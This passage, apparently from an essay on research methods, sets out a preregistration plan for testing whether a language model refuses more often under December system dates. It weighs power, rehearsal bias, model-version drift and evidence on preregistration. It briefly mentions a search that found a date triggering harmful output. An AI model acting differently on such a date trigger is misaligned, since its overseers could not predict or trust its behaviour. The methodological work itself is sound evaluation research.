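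| Placebo control | 19 small rewordings of the system message, each run under the same three non-December dates and compared with the original wording. |
| Primary outcome | The share of answers that a named classifier labels as refusals. A person checks 300 random answers. Neither sees the date. |
| Primary test | A mixed model with random effects for items and dates, at the 5% level. |
| Family of tests | The primary test only. |
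| Equivalence bound | 1 percentage point, using the 90% interval. |
| Stopping rule | Complete every run, then analyse once. |
| Failed generations | Retry a crash up to three times with the same seed. If it still fails, drop the item under every date. Label cut-off answers by the text they contain and count empty ones as non-refusals. Report how often each happens in December and in other months. |
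| Exploratory analyses | Single dates, differences between years, Christmas week, answer length and types of request. |

Two reasons to test this model are that its output changes most in mid-December and mid-January, and that refusals were its main failure under unusual dates. The plan compares December with all the other months, rather than with May alone, because an unusual May could create a difference by itself.

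The pilot has to estimate the quantities that determine whether 600 items and 45 dates are enough. Suppose the refusal rate varies between dates with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and items' reactions vary with a standard deviation of 5 points for December and 10 points for particular dates. Suppose also that the average sampling variance is 0.03. The standard error of the December effect is then about 0.32 points, which gives the test 80% power to detect an effect of 0.9 points. If the true effect is zero, the experiment has an 86% chance of showing that any effect is within the 1-point bound. The main comparison requires 108,000 answers and the placebos another 136,800.

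The plan should also state what each result would mean. If refusals rise significantly in December and the change is larger than under every one of the 19 placebos, the experimenter can claim an effect specific to December. If some placebos change the refusal rate as much, the model may simply be sensitive to small edits. If the 90% interval lies within 1 point of zero, the effect is negligible. If the interval includes zero but extends more than 1 point from it, the result is inconclusive.

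### Rehearsals, pilots and changing models

An experimenter could run this plan in secret, see whether it works and register it afterwards. Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. The template requires researchers to disclose earlier trials and confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing prevents someone from "preregistering" a study they have already run.

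Rehearsing the experiment is especially misleading with greedy decoding, because the same prompts give the same answers each time. If an experimenter tries 20 harmless dates, finds one with p = 0.03 and registers a test of that date on the same items, the registered run will give p = 0.03 again.

The experimenter can prevent this by drawing new items and dates after registration, just as new items prevent it when a date was chosen by a search. The experimenter could still register twenty studies and publish only one, and readers can detect that only if the registry keeps all twenty public.

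Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, object that a rule requiring fresh data would allow only one registered study per dataset. In date experiments, this is less of a problem for dates than for items, since three years contain 1,096 dates, and experimenters can also write new items. Before the main study in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan ran preliminary tests of seven kinds of behaviour, chose the two that had changed most and wrote new questions for both. For one of them, the measured drop in acceptable answers was about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 on the new questions. Effects chosen for their size usually shrink in this way when they are measured again.

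Pilots are still necessary, since a prompt may confuse the model or the classifier may miss the model's refusals. Vaccaro suggests registering in stages, with rules for what happens after the pilot. In a date-perturbation experiment, one rule could be to switch to a second named set of requests if the model refuses fewer than 2% of those in the pilot. The main analysis then excludes the pilot's items and dates.

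With a hosted model, the plan also has to cover changes to the model. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An experimenter should register a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the experiment. The plan can specify how large a change in those answers would require restarting the whole experiment.

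If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the experiment. Vaccaro recommends keeping every input and output for this reason. Other researchers can use complete logs to rescore the answers or look for a second date in the prompt, but not to find out how the model would have answered new questions. Someone else should therefore rerun the experiment while the model is still available. That person should draw new items and dates and write the code from the registered plan, because reusing the original program would repeat its errors.

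### Does preregistration reduce false findings?

Most of the evidence on preregistration comes from other fields. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared preregistered and non-preregistered studies in parapsychology, and summarised earlier comparisons in psychology by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, and Toth and colleagues. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones on related topics. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined sports science. The table gives the share of results that supported the researchers' hypotheses, though the studies counted such results differently.

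| Comparison | Preregistered (%) | Not preregistered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz | 64 | 79 |
| Psychology, Scheel and colleagues (registered reports) | 44 | 96 |
| Psychology, Toth and colleagues | 48 | 66 |
| Psychology, van den Akker and colleagues | about 68 | about 68 |
| Sports science, Bennett and colleagues | 45 | 56 |
| Parapsychology, Wiseman and Watt | 16 | 47 |

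Five of the six comparisons favour preregistration, but none assigned studies to it at random. Researchers who preregister may be more careful anyway, or may test riskier ideas. Van den Akker and colleagues matched their studies by topic, left out registered reports and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered studies. Vaccaro mistakenly cites their paper as evidence of both. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more power analyses. Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, so an increase in true positives could have hidden a fall in false positives.

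The parapsychology result is useful because many scientists doubt that there is any effect to find. If psychic abilities don't exist, every supported hypothesis is a false positive. In that case, preregistration was associated with a much lower false-positive rate, but the preregistered rate of 16% is still about three times the nominal 5%. Preregistration can't correct a flawed experiment, such as one in which participants pick up clues through their ordinary senses.

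The quality of the plan seems to matter. The parapsychology registry reviews each plan, asks for revisions to almost all of them and doesn't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. In sports science, by contrast, 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* examined 15,992 test statistics from trials in leading economics journals and found no evidence that registration alone helped, but signs of improvement when researchers had also registered a detailed analysis plan. A date experiment that registers only "we will test whether December matters" would still let researchers choose among all 24 analyses.

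Another objection is that preregistration discourages exploration. In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues that presents both sides, one speaker gives the example of a study that mapped how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages. The people who ran that study could hardly have predicted which patterns would be interesting. If conferences come to favour registered studies, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses.

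There is some evidence against this worry. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as equally novel and creative, and more rigorous. But they could judge only completed studies, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how many unusual projects researchers never started.

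Exploration has been valuable in research on dates. Zahran and colleagues used an automated search to find a harmful date, 17 January 3846, that nobody would have registered as a prediction. An experimenter could register such a search without predicting its result, by fixing the algorithm, the number of steps, the rule for choosing a date and the items for the final test.
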